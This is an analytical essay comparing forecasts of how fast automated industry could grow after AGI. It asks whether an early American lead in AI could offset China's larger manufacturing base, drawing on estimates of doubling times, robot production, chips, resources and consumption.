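Even some people who are confident America will win in AI expect its lead to be short. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, puts China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group thinks techniques leak because companies can learn a lot by talking to a rival's AI, reading the rival's papers and hiring its researchers.

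Suppose each country's industry starts doubling every year as soon as the country has the necessary AI, and the United States has it three to six months before China. American industry would grow by 19 to 41 percent before China's started. China currently leads by 1.6 to one in manufacturing value added, so it would still be ahead by between 1.1 and 1.3 to one, and would stay ahead because both would then grow at the same rate. A six-month American lead would cancel China's advantage only if industry doubled in less than nine months, and a three-month lead only if it doubled in less than four and a half.

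The AI Futures Project's own argument rests on chips. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI development and China about 15 percent, and it expected those shares to last through 2027. This is a problem for arguments that rely on AI spreading quickly, since a copied AI is of little use without chips to run it. But controlling a robot takes much less computing than training the AI that controls it. Unitree's G1, an advanced Chinese humanoid robot, uses a Chinese processor, according to *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm invests in technology companies and stands to gain from the lighter regulation it recommends. The AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI starts rapidly improving itself only in the 2030s, when China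 might make many advanced chips of its own.

China may also be quicker to put AI to work. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China's advantage is in deploying new technology at scale, after decades of automating its factories. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a Chinese government plan for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027, but calls the plan's targets vague. The evidence on actual use is mixed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15 percent of working-age Chinese. China still had more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million. But these figures include people who use chatbots for tasks like writing emails, so they don't measure factory automation.

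### AI-directed workers in existing plants

An AI without good robots can still direct human workers. Forethought expects physical output to rise tenfold at this stage, an estimate Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached by multiplying three guesses.

Davidson and Hadshar base their factor of two for better-guided workers on differences in output and pay. Within a single firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and American labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. Their factor of three for better-run firms is the gap between top firms and the average one. Multiplying these factors by two for a doubled manual workforce gives twelve, which they round to about ten. They say they are uncertain about all of these estimates.

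The tenfold gain multiplies whatever a country already has, because advice is useful only to a worker who has equipment and materials. Suppose Large has an industrial stock of 300 units and Small has 100, and each produces half that amount a year, as the invented economy did earlier. Large makes 150 and Small makes 50. If AI direction raises both tenfold, they make 1,500 and 500. If each still puts a fifth of its output into equipment, and some of that replaces what wears out, Large adds about 280 units to its stock in the first year and Small adds about 93. Large's addition is almost three times Small's entire starting stock.

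A tenfold multiplier is probably too high. Top firms are productive partly because they have better machines, which advice can't supply. A machine that runs 40 hours a week could run at most 4.2 times as long, and blast furnaces and chip plants already run around the clock. But a smaller multiplier doesn't necessarily weaken the case for the existing base. If equipment is the limit, former office workers will be most useful where there are idle machines for them to run, and a country with more factories probably has more idle machines.

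The order in which countries reach this stage is a more serious problem. If Small used AI to direct its workers while Large didn't, the tenfold gain in output would outweigh Large's threefold lead, and Small would make 500 a year against Large's 150. Small would match Large's stock in a little over two and a half years if it still invested only a fifth of its output, in about 11 months if it invested half, and in less than six months if it kept consumption at today's level and put everything else into equipment.

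The six-month figure is unrealistic because it assumes that clothing factories and restaurants can start making machine tools. Large would also be unlikely to wait that long, since a government that saw its rival's output rise tenfold would have good reason to hurry. Forethought thinks this stage could spread quickly because it needs only better thinking from AI, although regulation and workers' ability to adapt would affect the pace.

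Existing factories would also have to make the first good robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that people will need to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, so growth would pick up gradually. Forethought expects a period in which firms convert existing equipment to robot production. By the time they need entirely new factories, better robots should have made those cheaper to build. A country with more equipment to convert could make more robots in this period, and its head start in robots would carry over into everything the robots built. Kokotajlo thinks a small country could outgrow the world, but according to Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him, he also thinks physical bodies and infrastructure will be the main obstacle to real-world influence once AGI exists in data centres.

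### Where the robots would be built

Davidson also argues that most manufacturing after AGI will take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. American companies would have abundant AI to do mental work, but that work would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. He imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to use German factories to build robots. The robots would be built in Germany whether or not American companies kept most of the profit, which one company with a monopoly might do but several competing companies might not, leaving most of it to the German firms.

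In the argument Forethought published, the initial geographic distribution of robots would sustain itself, because each generation would build the next in the same place. The United States produces about 17 percent of the world's manufacturing value added. If the first robots were distributed in the same proportions as manufacturing and multiplied equally fast everywhere, the US share of robots would still be about 17 percent after any number of doublings.

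Companies could ship robots to the United States, but this would raise its share of the world's machines slowly. If a tenth of the new machines made abroad in each doubling went there, the American share would reach half only after about ten doublings. A government determined to bring production home could raise it faster, but it would have to divert a large part of the world's output for years.

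"Outside the United States" includes Germany and Japan as well as China, so Davidson's argument supports the case against American dominance more strongly than the case for Chinese dominance. China would benefit in the way he describes only if American companies sold it their AI or it had comparable AI of its own. The American government could ban those sales, but Davidson notes that a broad export ban would cost American companies a lot of revenue and could send their customers to Chinese competitors. Rhodium Group thinks Chinese models already appeal to foreign companies because they are cheap, nearly as good as the best, and can be downloaded and run on equipment the user controls.

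Davidson leaves open whether American companies could buy up the world's factories. Other governments might not allow it. a16z recounts that Germany changed its rules on foreign investment after a Chinese company bought KUKA, a leading German maker of industrial robots, in 2016. Ownership would also matter less in a war, because a government can seize factories on its own territory regardless of who owns them.

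The location of industry could affect the start gap too. Rhodium's analysts think China's hold on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries is strong enough to restrict the spread of robots in the United States. Robots need motors, most of which need magnets. If China cut off supplies, an American lead in AI might not become a lead in production until the United States and its allies had built their own mines and magnet plants. American control over chips could delay China in the same way.

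### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who also works at Forethought, discuss the related possibility that an authoritarian state could reach AGI after a rival and still end up with the most industry. They also consider why such a government might have a built-in advantage once industry grows explosively.

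A country might gain such an advantage by controlling consumption. A government that doesn't face elections could hold consumption down for several years and put nearly all output into equipment, while voters in a democracy might want to enjoy some of the new wealth. If Large grew at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything and Small grew at only 0.4, even a four-year head start would keep Small ahead for 15 months after Large began.

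Authoritarian governments might also find it easier to build quickly. a16z complains that American robotics companies must spend time and money on permits, that dockworkers' unions have resisted automation for years, and that labour productivity in American construction fell by more than 30 percent between 1970 and 2020. China has unstaffed factories that run in the dark, including one operated by the phone and car maker Xiaomi. a16z thinks the closest American equivalent is Tesla's battery plant in Nevada, which it describes as 90 percent automated.

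a16z's evidence supports a Chinese advantage better than an authoritarian one. It credits China's success in robotics mostly to fierce competition, clusters of suppliers and low barriers to new companies, with subsidies as a smaller factor. A democracy could have all of these. Binder also finds, in his conversation with Moorhouse, that an automated economy would double roughly once a year even under heavy regulation. Rules that slow the first factories might cost a country months, and then its growth could be nearly as fast as anyone else's.

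A lasting difference in saving would be more damaging, but Binder expects competition to prevent one. I doubt a democracy would keep consuming half its output while its rival's industry visibly pulled away. But it might take a year or two to react, and with industry doubling every year, that delay would set it back considerably.

Davidson has since treated Chinese industrial dominance as a possibility worth planning for. In Forethought's *ForeWord*, he and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. They suggest SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity.

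### Training data from working robots

People who think the existing industrial base decides who leads also argue that a larger base would improve robots faster. a16z calls this "flywheel momentum". A country with more robots at work collects more data, uses it to improve its robots, and so puts more robots to work. If this is right, Large would grow faster than Small, and its lead would widen.

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes a small-scale version of this loop that researchers have built. A robot records what it sees while doing a useful job. A person or program selects reliable examples from the recordings, the researchers use them to update the AI model that controls the robot, and the robot goes back to work.

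Larger robot fleets help with training, at least up to a point. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers trained a shared model on the experience of up to 96 robots, with the same collection time for each robot. On a phone-packaging task, increasing the fleet from 16 robots to 96 raised the success rate from 86.7 to 98.3 percent. But with another training method, performance levelled off on two tasks as the fleet grew, and it fell on a stool-assembly task. A country would have hundreds of thousands of robots, and an experiment with 96 can't establish their value.

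The variety of the data also matters. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reviews studies in which robot performance improves with more data along a rough power law, meaning each doubling of the data removes a similar fraction of the remaining errors. In these studies, varied data often helped more than further examples of the same situation. Ten thousand robots welding the same car door would learn very little from each other. China's advantage would come from the range of its factories, and a16z describes a wide variety of them, many fitted with cameras and sensors. However, the studies mostly concern training before deployment, so they don't directly describe robots that keep learning on the job.

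A power law would also make Large's data advantage temporary, in the sense that Small's robots would become as good as Large's are now once Small had collected as much data. If Small had a third as much data as Large and its data doubled every year, it would be 19 months behind, the same delay that having a third as many factories would cause.

Small could also get data without many factories. One early experiment, cited in *Physical AI* (2026), collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts with no more than 14 robots. Grasping suits this approach because a robot can tell whether it is holding something, while on harder tasks people or trained models must judge whether the robot succeeded. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes purpose-built training grounds, including a mock home, that supply data alongside simulations. Such facilities cost far less than a national manufacturing industry.

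I think the data argument is strongest before full automation. Early on, a shortage of data could prevent robots from doing ordinary factory work, and China could reach full automation first because it has more robots to learn from. After AGI, if Binder is right that an AI able to do any desk job could also control a robot, large fleets would matter much less for teaching robots basic skills. They might still reveal small improvements that no one would find in a laboratory.

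### What could make the old ratio misleading

The existing industrial base decides the contest only if the rival's lead in production stays short. With China's present 1.6-to-one advantage and production doubling every year, that lead would have to be less than eight months. The two sides would also have to keep growing at similar rates, so China would need to copy American improvements to robots about as fast as they appeared.

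China's existing factories would also have to be useful in an automated economy. If only half of Large's stock of 300 could help to build more industry, while all of Small's 100 could, the effective ratio would be 1.5 and the lead would be worth seven months instead of 19. If instead all of Large's stock could help but only half of Small's, the ratio would be six and the lead would be worth 31 months. The value of the lead could therefore vary by two years, depending on details such as how many machine tools each country has and what it can make without imports.

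Rhodium's analysts add that China's strengths depend on access to foreign markets, and that without it, China could be left with factories it can't use. That is a serious weakness for a country that exports robots today, but it would matter less in an industrial explosion, when an economy could use most of the machines it made to build more industry at home.

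## How short the doubling time could be

Estimates of how quickly automated industry could double run from days to decades, and how much an existing industrial base matters depends on the doubling time. At a continuous growth rate of g per year, a threefold lead is equivalent to ln(3)/g years of growth. That is about 44 years at 2.5 percent and a little over two years at 50 percent.

Binder's doubling time of about a year is the most detailed estimate. People who expect machines to keep improving think industry could then grow much faster. Many economists expect far slower growth, because they doubt that machines will soon take over every task.

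### How fast an economy can copy itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with the American input-output table for 2017, which shows how much 398 industries buy from one another for each dollar of output. He adds a table of the equipment and buildings each industry must own per dollar of annual output, and another of how much it must replace each year as they wear out.

An economy with only two industries shows how to calculate a growth rate from such tables. One industry makes machines and the other puts up buildings. To make a dollar of machines a year, the machine industry needs one dollar of machines and two dollars of buildings. The building industry works outdoors, so to make a dollar of buildings a year it needs one dollar of machines and no buildings. Suppose nothing wears out and the economy adds everything it makes to its stock of machines and buildings. Its growth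 then depends on the mix of goods it makes.

| Yearly output | Machines needed | Buildings needed | Growth of machines | Growth of buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 machines, 1 building | 3 | 4 | 67% | 25% |
| 1 machine, 2 buildings | 3 | 2 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 machine, 1 building | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, buildings grow so slowly that the machine industry soon runs short of them. In the second row, machines fall behind. With equal amounts, both grow at 50 percent a year, and no other mix lets the slower good grow that fast.

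The capital requirements form a two-by-two matrix. Multiplying the mix (1, 1) by that matrix gives (2, 2), which is the stock needed to produce the mix. The factor of 2 is an eigenvalue, a number by which a matrix scales a particular mix without changing its proportions. The other eigenvalue is −1, but its mix includes a negative amount of one good, which is impossible to produce. The maximum growth rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue. Here that is 0.5 a year, which gives a doubling time of 17 months. By a standard theorem, the matrix for 398 industries also has exactly one mix in which everything grows together.

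Wear and materials lower the growth rate. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, growth in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If each industry also uses up a fifth of its own product, as a steel mill uses steel, growth falls to 0.3. A threefold lead then equals 3.7 years of growth instead of 2.2.

Binder's tables include public property that factories depend on, such as roads and water systems, which raises the American capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He finds that if labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Once he allows for the cost of robots and computers, machinery rises from 1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction rises from 5 percent to almost 20 percent.

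The method has worked on a more modest problem. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was forecasting five years ahead for an economy much like the one he had measured, and no country has ever had the mix of industries that Binder's calculation requires.

The table shows how Binder's estimate changes as he adds each cost, using the figures he revised in May 2026. In the "emergency" columns, plants run as they would in a wartime mobilisation, with normal stops for maintenance, while in the others they never stop. He expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

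| Costs included so far | Growth a year, emergency | Threefold lead worth | Growth a year, nonstop | Threefold lead worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 16 months | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 17 months | 1.26 | 10 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 19 months | 1.20 | 11 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 22 months | 0.95 | 14 months |
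| Consumption | 0.32 | 41 months | 0.57 | 23 months |

With everything except consumption included, industry doubles in 1.2 years at emergency hours and in nine months if it runs nonstop. Including consumption lengthens these times to 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively.

Binder also applied a coarser version of the method to other rich countries, assuming free labour. The rates were 0.39 a year for Germany, 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. The American rate is 0.61 with the detailed tables, so some of the spread may reflect the data more than the economies. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data, but he would expect China's rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less equipment. If he is right and countries start on the same date, China's lead would widen, but his guess is too uncertain to rely on.

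### Robots and chips

The economy would take far longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself, because robots are a small part of what it has to build. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is 1.4 percent of output and data centres are 0.5 percent. Most of the rest comes from industries such as construction, machinery and metals.

His estimate for computing is more speculative. He assumes that a server with eight AI chips, costing $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, could do the thinking of about 130 workers. The worker figure depends on how much computing power is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude.

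If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency hours falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the break-even head start for a threefold lead rises from 17 months to 29. Growth would still be fast, but Binder's August claim that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth is hard to reconcile with his own May figures.

Readers who commented on the calculation were more worried about the supply of chips than their price. One had assumed that the main obstacle to doubling industry every year would be doubling production of the most advanced chips. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that a country could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. The reader doubted this, because a complex industry with long lead times might not grow that fast however much money it received, and the limit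 might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another reader thought that the machines that print the finest chips might be hard to multiply, but that production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand. Binder said he was sceptical of a chip bottleneck but had not investigated it in detail, and that one could be hidden inside a larger sector in his tables.

The model cannot settle the question because it assumes that an industry with enough inputs can always expand. It includes the cost of a chip plant but not the possibility that only a few firms know how to equip one. AI that could do those firms' engineering would help, though it could not speed up every physical step.

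Better software might also relieve a chip shortage. Forethought says AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. At that pace, a fixed stock of chips could control twice as many robots each year, enough for industry to double yearly with no new chips. But those gains came while AI companies were rapidly adding computing power for research, and they might slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. If chips held industry to one doubling every two years, a threefold lead would equal a head start of 3.2 years.

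### Mines, oil and building sites

Most metals would barely slow growth. Of those used in bulk, copper is the most constraining. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, ore mined in 1900 was about 2 percent copper, and today's is about 0.5 percent. In an economy ten times the size, it would be about 0.15 percent, and each ton of copper would need roughly three times as much mining equipment. Below about 0.1 percent, copper is mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is plentiful and could replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, scarcer metals would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year, which adds about two weeks to the head start that a threefold lead represents.

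Oil would run out much sooner. The world has used nearly 1,600 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the meantime. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than is left. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer still, but burning it would severely damage the climate.

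The 0.59 and 0.95 figures assume that mining and energy need twice as much equipment as they do now. That is reasonable for the first doubling or so, but a much larger economy would have to run mostly on electricity. Assuming emergency hours and his projected costs for 2030, Binder finds growth of 0.45 a year with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power. A threefold lead is then worth 29 months with solar or 26 with nuclear, compared with 17 on fossil fuels. None of these three figures includes construction delays. The solar estimate also includes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader that this is too little for a reliable supply, so a solar economy would grow more slowly than he estimates.

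These limits would affect how far an industrial explosion could go more than who led at the beginning. A country that starts at a third of its rival's size needs only 1.6 doublings to catch up, and tripling one country's industry takes much less oil than tripling the whole world's.

Construction delays affect growth from the beginning. Suppose an economy could grow at a rate b if each new machine or building started work immediately, but each one actually takes L years to start. Growth then satisfies

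g = b × e^(−gL).

With b at 0.79 and L at half a year, g is 0.59. Binder's full model gives 0.58 when both equipment and buildings take that long. The same delay slows a faster economy more, because it forgoes more growth in each month of waiting. If machines became twice as productive, b would double to 1.58, but g would rise only to 0.97.

Epoch AI finds that building a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China, though ten to twelve is more usual, and takes two years or more in most Western countries. Money is spent gradually during construction, so the average dollar is tied up for about half the building time before the factory is finished. In Binder's table of delays, a six-month building time corresponds to growth of about 0.70 a year and a two-year building time to about 0.59, before he allows for costlier mining and energy. If China kept this advantage for ten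 years, it would triple in size relative to the United States. But Binder expects robot crews working around the clock to build in three to six months in any country. The United States would grow at the slower rate if its government chose to keep the present permitting system.

### How much people would consume

Consumption lowers Binder's estimate more than any other single cost. He uses a standard model in which a planner chooses how much to consume now and how much to invest. The economy then grows at

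g = (gmax − ρ) / η,

where gmax is the maximum growth rate. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its appeal. Binder's results correspond to ρ of about 0.1 and η of about 1.5.

These choices are debatable. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common value for η was 1 and the average was 1.35. With η at 1 and the same ρ, growth at emergency hours would be 0.49 instead of 0.32, and a threefold lead would be worth 27 months instead of 41. A planner who feared war or another catastrophe might discount the future more and invest less, although fear of a rival could also push a government to invest more. The model's planner has no rivals, so Binder treats the consumption figures only as an illustration.

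### Simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar used two much simpler methods for Forethought, and both gave about a year. The first compares what American manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their equipment and buildings, which suggests a doubling time of two years. This figure leaves out the cost of labour, but they think that running factories day and night would more than make up for it. They also expect AI to make factories two to four times as productive, which shortens the doubling time to a year or less.

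Their second method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost. They assume that it works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive, which makes it worth about $240,000 a year at an American labourer's wage. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar note that the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a company normally spreads that cost over ten years but must recover it in one, the factory adds ten times as much to the cost of each robot. This and the expense of rushed construction raise their estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human office work lowers it to about one. They give this method less weight. Elsewhere they summarise their findings less confidently as "on the order of a few years". If that means three years, a threefold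 lead equals 4.8 years of growth instead of 19 months.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar payback argument. Their example is a robot that replaces $250,000 of labour a year, costs $100,000 to buy and about $25,000 a year to run, and so pays for itself in less than six months. They suggest that outside investors would add money until the market was full, so the number of robots could grow faster than reinvested earnings alone would allow.

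This is a better estimate for the first robots than for an entire economy. The first robots could work night shifts at machines that already exist, and would earn roughly a human wage. Later robots would need new machines, and the price of labour would fall as they multiplied. MacAskill and Moorhouse's other example allows for this. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. A threefold lead then equals 3.9 years of growth, compared with about ten months if industry doubled every six months.

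### Better methods and better machines

All of Binder's figures so far assume that factories keep using 2017 methods, except that robots replace the workers. He thinks the true rate would be higher, since those methods suit human workers earning human wages. He has since estimated how much higher it could be without any new inventions.

Automated firms would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and removing these raises growth at emergency hours to 0.88 a year. Other improvements involve going back to older methods. Over the past seventy years, American industry has replaced workers with increasingly expensive equipment. When robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and a lot of it. Binder's model selected the best method for each of 97 products from five tables dating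 from 1947 to 2017. Together with further changes, this raised growth to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year.

Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. At those rates, a threefold lead equals seven to thirteen months of growth. The evidence for the higher figures is weak. An AI model, Claude, estimated how far firms could cut the cost of each type of equipment, with no measurements to support the estimates. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new mix of methods.

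Machines would also improve as industry built more of them. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before a product's cost halves. The estimates are between one and ten doublings for most industries, and about three for the economy as a whole. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need between one and five. Halving the cost of robots and the other equipment they work with would double the growth rate.

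If industry starts by doubling every year and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After a little over five years, industry would be 512 times its original size and doubling every six weeks. If both countries had benefited equally from the improvements, a threefold lead would then equal about ten weeks of growth.

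Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats take about six weeks. Forethought also roughly calculates how much cheaper robots would become if their makers kept learning from production until the Earth could support no more robots. The calculation assumes a billionfold increase, from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion.

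Industry as a whole is already far too large to grow a billionfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people now use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Davidson and Hadshar's robots would use 5 percent. Industry could therefore grow about 500-fold, or nine doublings, before it used that much energy. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks by then. If that took five doublings instead, the doubling time would fall only to three and a half months. A doubling time of days or weeks would require the most optimistic learning rate, a much more efficient use of energy, or a very different kind of machine.

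Smaller machines might shorten the doubling time. An engineer who commented on Binder's work estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year. He cut his estimate to five weeks by assuming that the shop ran day and night and that everything in it was five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at small scale. With a five-week doubling time, a threefold lead equals eight weeks of growth. He acknowledged that ovens and electric motors do not speed up in the same way.

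Construction times also limit how short the doubling time could be. If factories took three months to build, an economy could double every week only if its machines were about 8,000 times as productive as weekly doubling would require with no construction delay. Growth that fast would need factories that people or robots could build in days.

### Robot production now

Binder and Forethought both estimate how fast an automated economy could grow if it existed. Epoch AI's three-year average describes robot production today, with human workers and ordinary demand, and it combines very different products.

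| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Threefold lead worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 16 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 13 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |

The two fastest-growing products are also the ones made in the smallest numbers. Epoch AI considers the humanoid trend unreliable because few humanoids can do useful work and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms already do useful work, and production of them takes eight years to double. But demand for them is limited because a robotic arm can do only a few kinds of task, so their slow growth gives little idea of how fast production would rise if robots could do nearly any job.

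Epoch AI looked at industries that faced sudden surges in demand. American production of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War mobilisation and by a factor of 2.8 each year afterwards. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with massive government funding. Epoch AI concludes that a similar shock could cut doubling times to between 10 and 16 months for the established kinds of robot, which would make a threefold lead equal to 16 to 25 months of growth.

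The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Epoch AI's standard humanoid needs six of one type and four of another. The world makes about three million of the first and two million of the second each year, enough for only about 500,000 humanoids even if all of them went into humanoids. That is thirty times current output, or five doublings, so at the recent pace production would reach this limit in two and a half years. Highly dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, and production would then reach the limit sooner.

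But reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips. They don't need clean rooms, and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres. Epoch AI thinks that strong demand could raise reducer production enough to support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. It assumes output of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. If useful robots arrived then, it considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Output would then double every 9 to 12 months, even with human workers in the factories.

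This is close to Binder's one-year doubling time but doesn't confirm it, because a small industry can grow quickly by drawing steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy. If all of industry tried to double at once, it would have no such outside supply. Epoch AI's figures suggest, though, that a shortage of robots would not slow growth for long. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, 10 million robots would replace 40 million workers.

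### Tasks that machines cannot do

The slowest estimates come from economists who doubt that machines will soon be able to do everything. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. The tasks that people still do are "weak links" that limit what the economy can produce as machines get better at everything else. In the January draft, accelerating automation makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

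Jones and Tonetti labelled the draft "very preliminary", and their March revision has different main results. They now find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. At that rate, a threefold lead equals 44 years of growth. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates so sharply that incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

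Their main result depends on how easily an economy can substitute one task for another, which they measure with an elasticity, σ. When σ is zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Their baseline is 0.5, which allows some substitution. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by a factor of

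(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

If s is 2 percent, roughly the share of software, output rises by only about 2 percent. If s is a third, their rough figure for all cognitive work, output rises by 50 percent. With s still at a third, the gain would be 14 percent if σ were 0.25, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti's growth forecast also depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks are being automated, which they estimate at about 2 percent a year. At that rate, reducing the number of human tasks tenfold would take 115 years. They got the estimate by asking ChatGPT to list 150 tasks for each industry and judge which of them machines were doing at various dates, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Even a careful count of past automation would be a poor guide if AGI arrived, because a system that could do any human job would automate many tasks at once.

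Other economists also expect small effects. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate Binder criticises, expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the choices behind his estimate and put the gain at 0.7 points. If growth would otherwise be 2.5 percent, these gains would cut the time needed to make up a threefold lead from 44 years to about 42 or 34. If either estimate is right, China's existing industrial lead is secure for a generation.

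The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once machines can do the last human tasks. Similarly, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model explodes only after the last weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree with Binder less about a fully automated economy than about whether and when there will be one.

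They also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast the value of everything an economy produces, including haircuts and medical care. Binder counts physical goods, and in his model only the tasks needed to make more machines can slow growth. A country's GDP could grow slowly while its stock of factories doubled every year, because goods become cheaper as they become plentiful and so count for less in GDP. The number of factories would matter more than GDP in a military contest.

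Jones and Tonetti's model supports the arithmetic in Binder's reply that twentyfold growth is still possible with one task in twenty unautomated. Twentyfold is the limit when σ is zero, the least favourable case for growth. At their baseline of 0.5, the limit would be 400-fold, because the economy could also use relatively less of the human task. Both figures assume that people initially did all the tasks and can move freely between them.

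At Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, growing twentyfold would take about five years, or 4.3 doublings, and Small needs only 1.6 doublings to match Large's present size. If one task in twenty resisted automation, it would therefore slow growth too late to stop Small from catching up after an early start. Binder's reply is weaker on how the economy reaches the point where only one task in twenty is left, because he assumes that AGI has already automated the other nineteen.

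If more tasks remained, the ceiling would be lower. When tasks must be done in fixed proportions and people still do a share u of them, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/u. If people still did half the work, Small could at most double, so it would never reach Large's present size, however early it started. It could reach that size only if machines did at least two-thirds of the work. Even then, if the remaining tasks were never automated, both countries would eventually grow by the same factor, and Large would again have three times as much industry as Small.

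## Why the first doubling is slow and what it does to a head start

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, and no country has such an economy. Before the United States could grow at its maximum rate, it would need far more machinery, metal and construction relative to everything else it makes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this shift would take several years. If Small automates two years before Large, it will spend those two years in the slowest-growing part of the shift.

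The table compares American output today with the mix that grows fastest, for the six existing industries with the largest shares in that mix.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

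Together these industries account for a tenth of output now and would account for more than three-fifths. These shares are only a rough guide because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal. But they show how little of the American economy makes things that help build a factory.

An economy can't switch to automated production quickly because new machine tools are made with existing ones, and few workshops are equipped to make them. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would restart, and factories might employ more people for a while.

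### The planner's problem

To find out how long the shift would take, Binder modelled the American economy as 71 industries, because using all 398 in his full table would have made the calculation too slow. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new equipment it gets.

No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows, though the planner may leave some of it idle. Each industry's output also has to cover every use of that good:

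output = materials for other industries + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment + consumption + net exports.

Consumption of each good stays at today's level, so the planner can't give people fewer shoes to make more steel. Net exports also stay at today's level, and only the output that remains can enlarge the capital stock.

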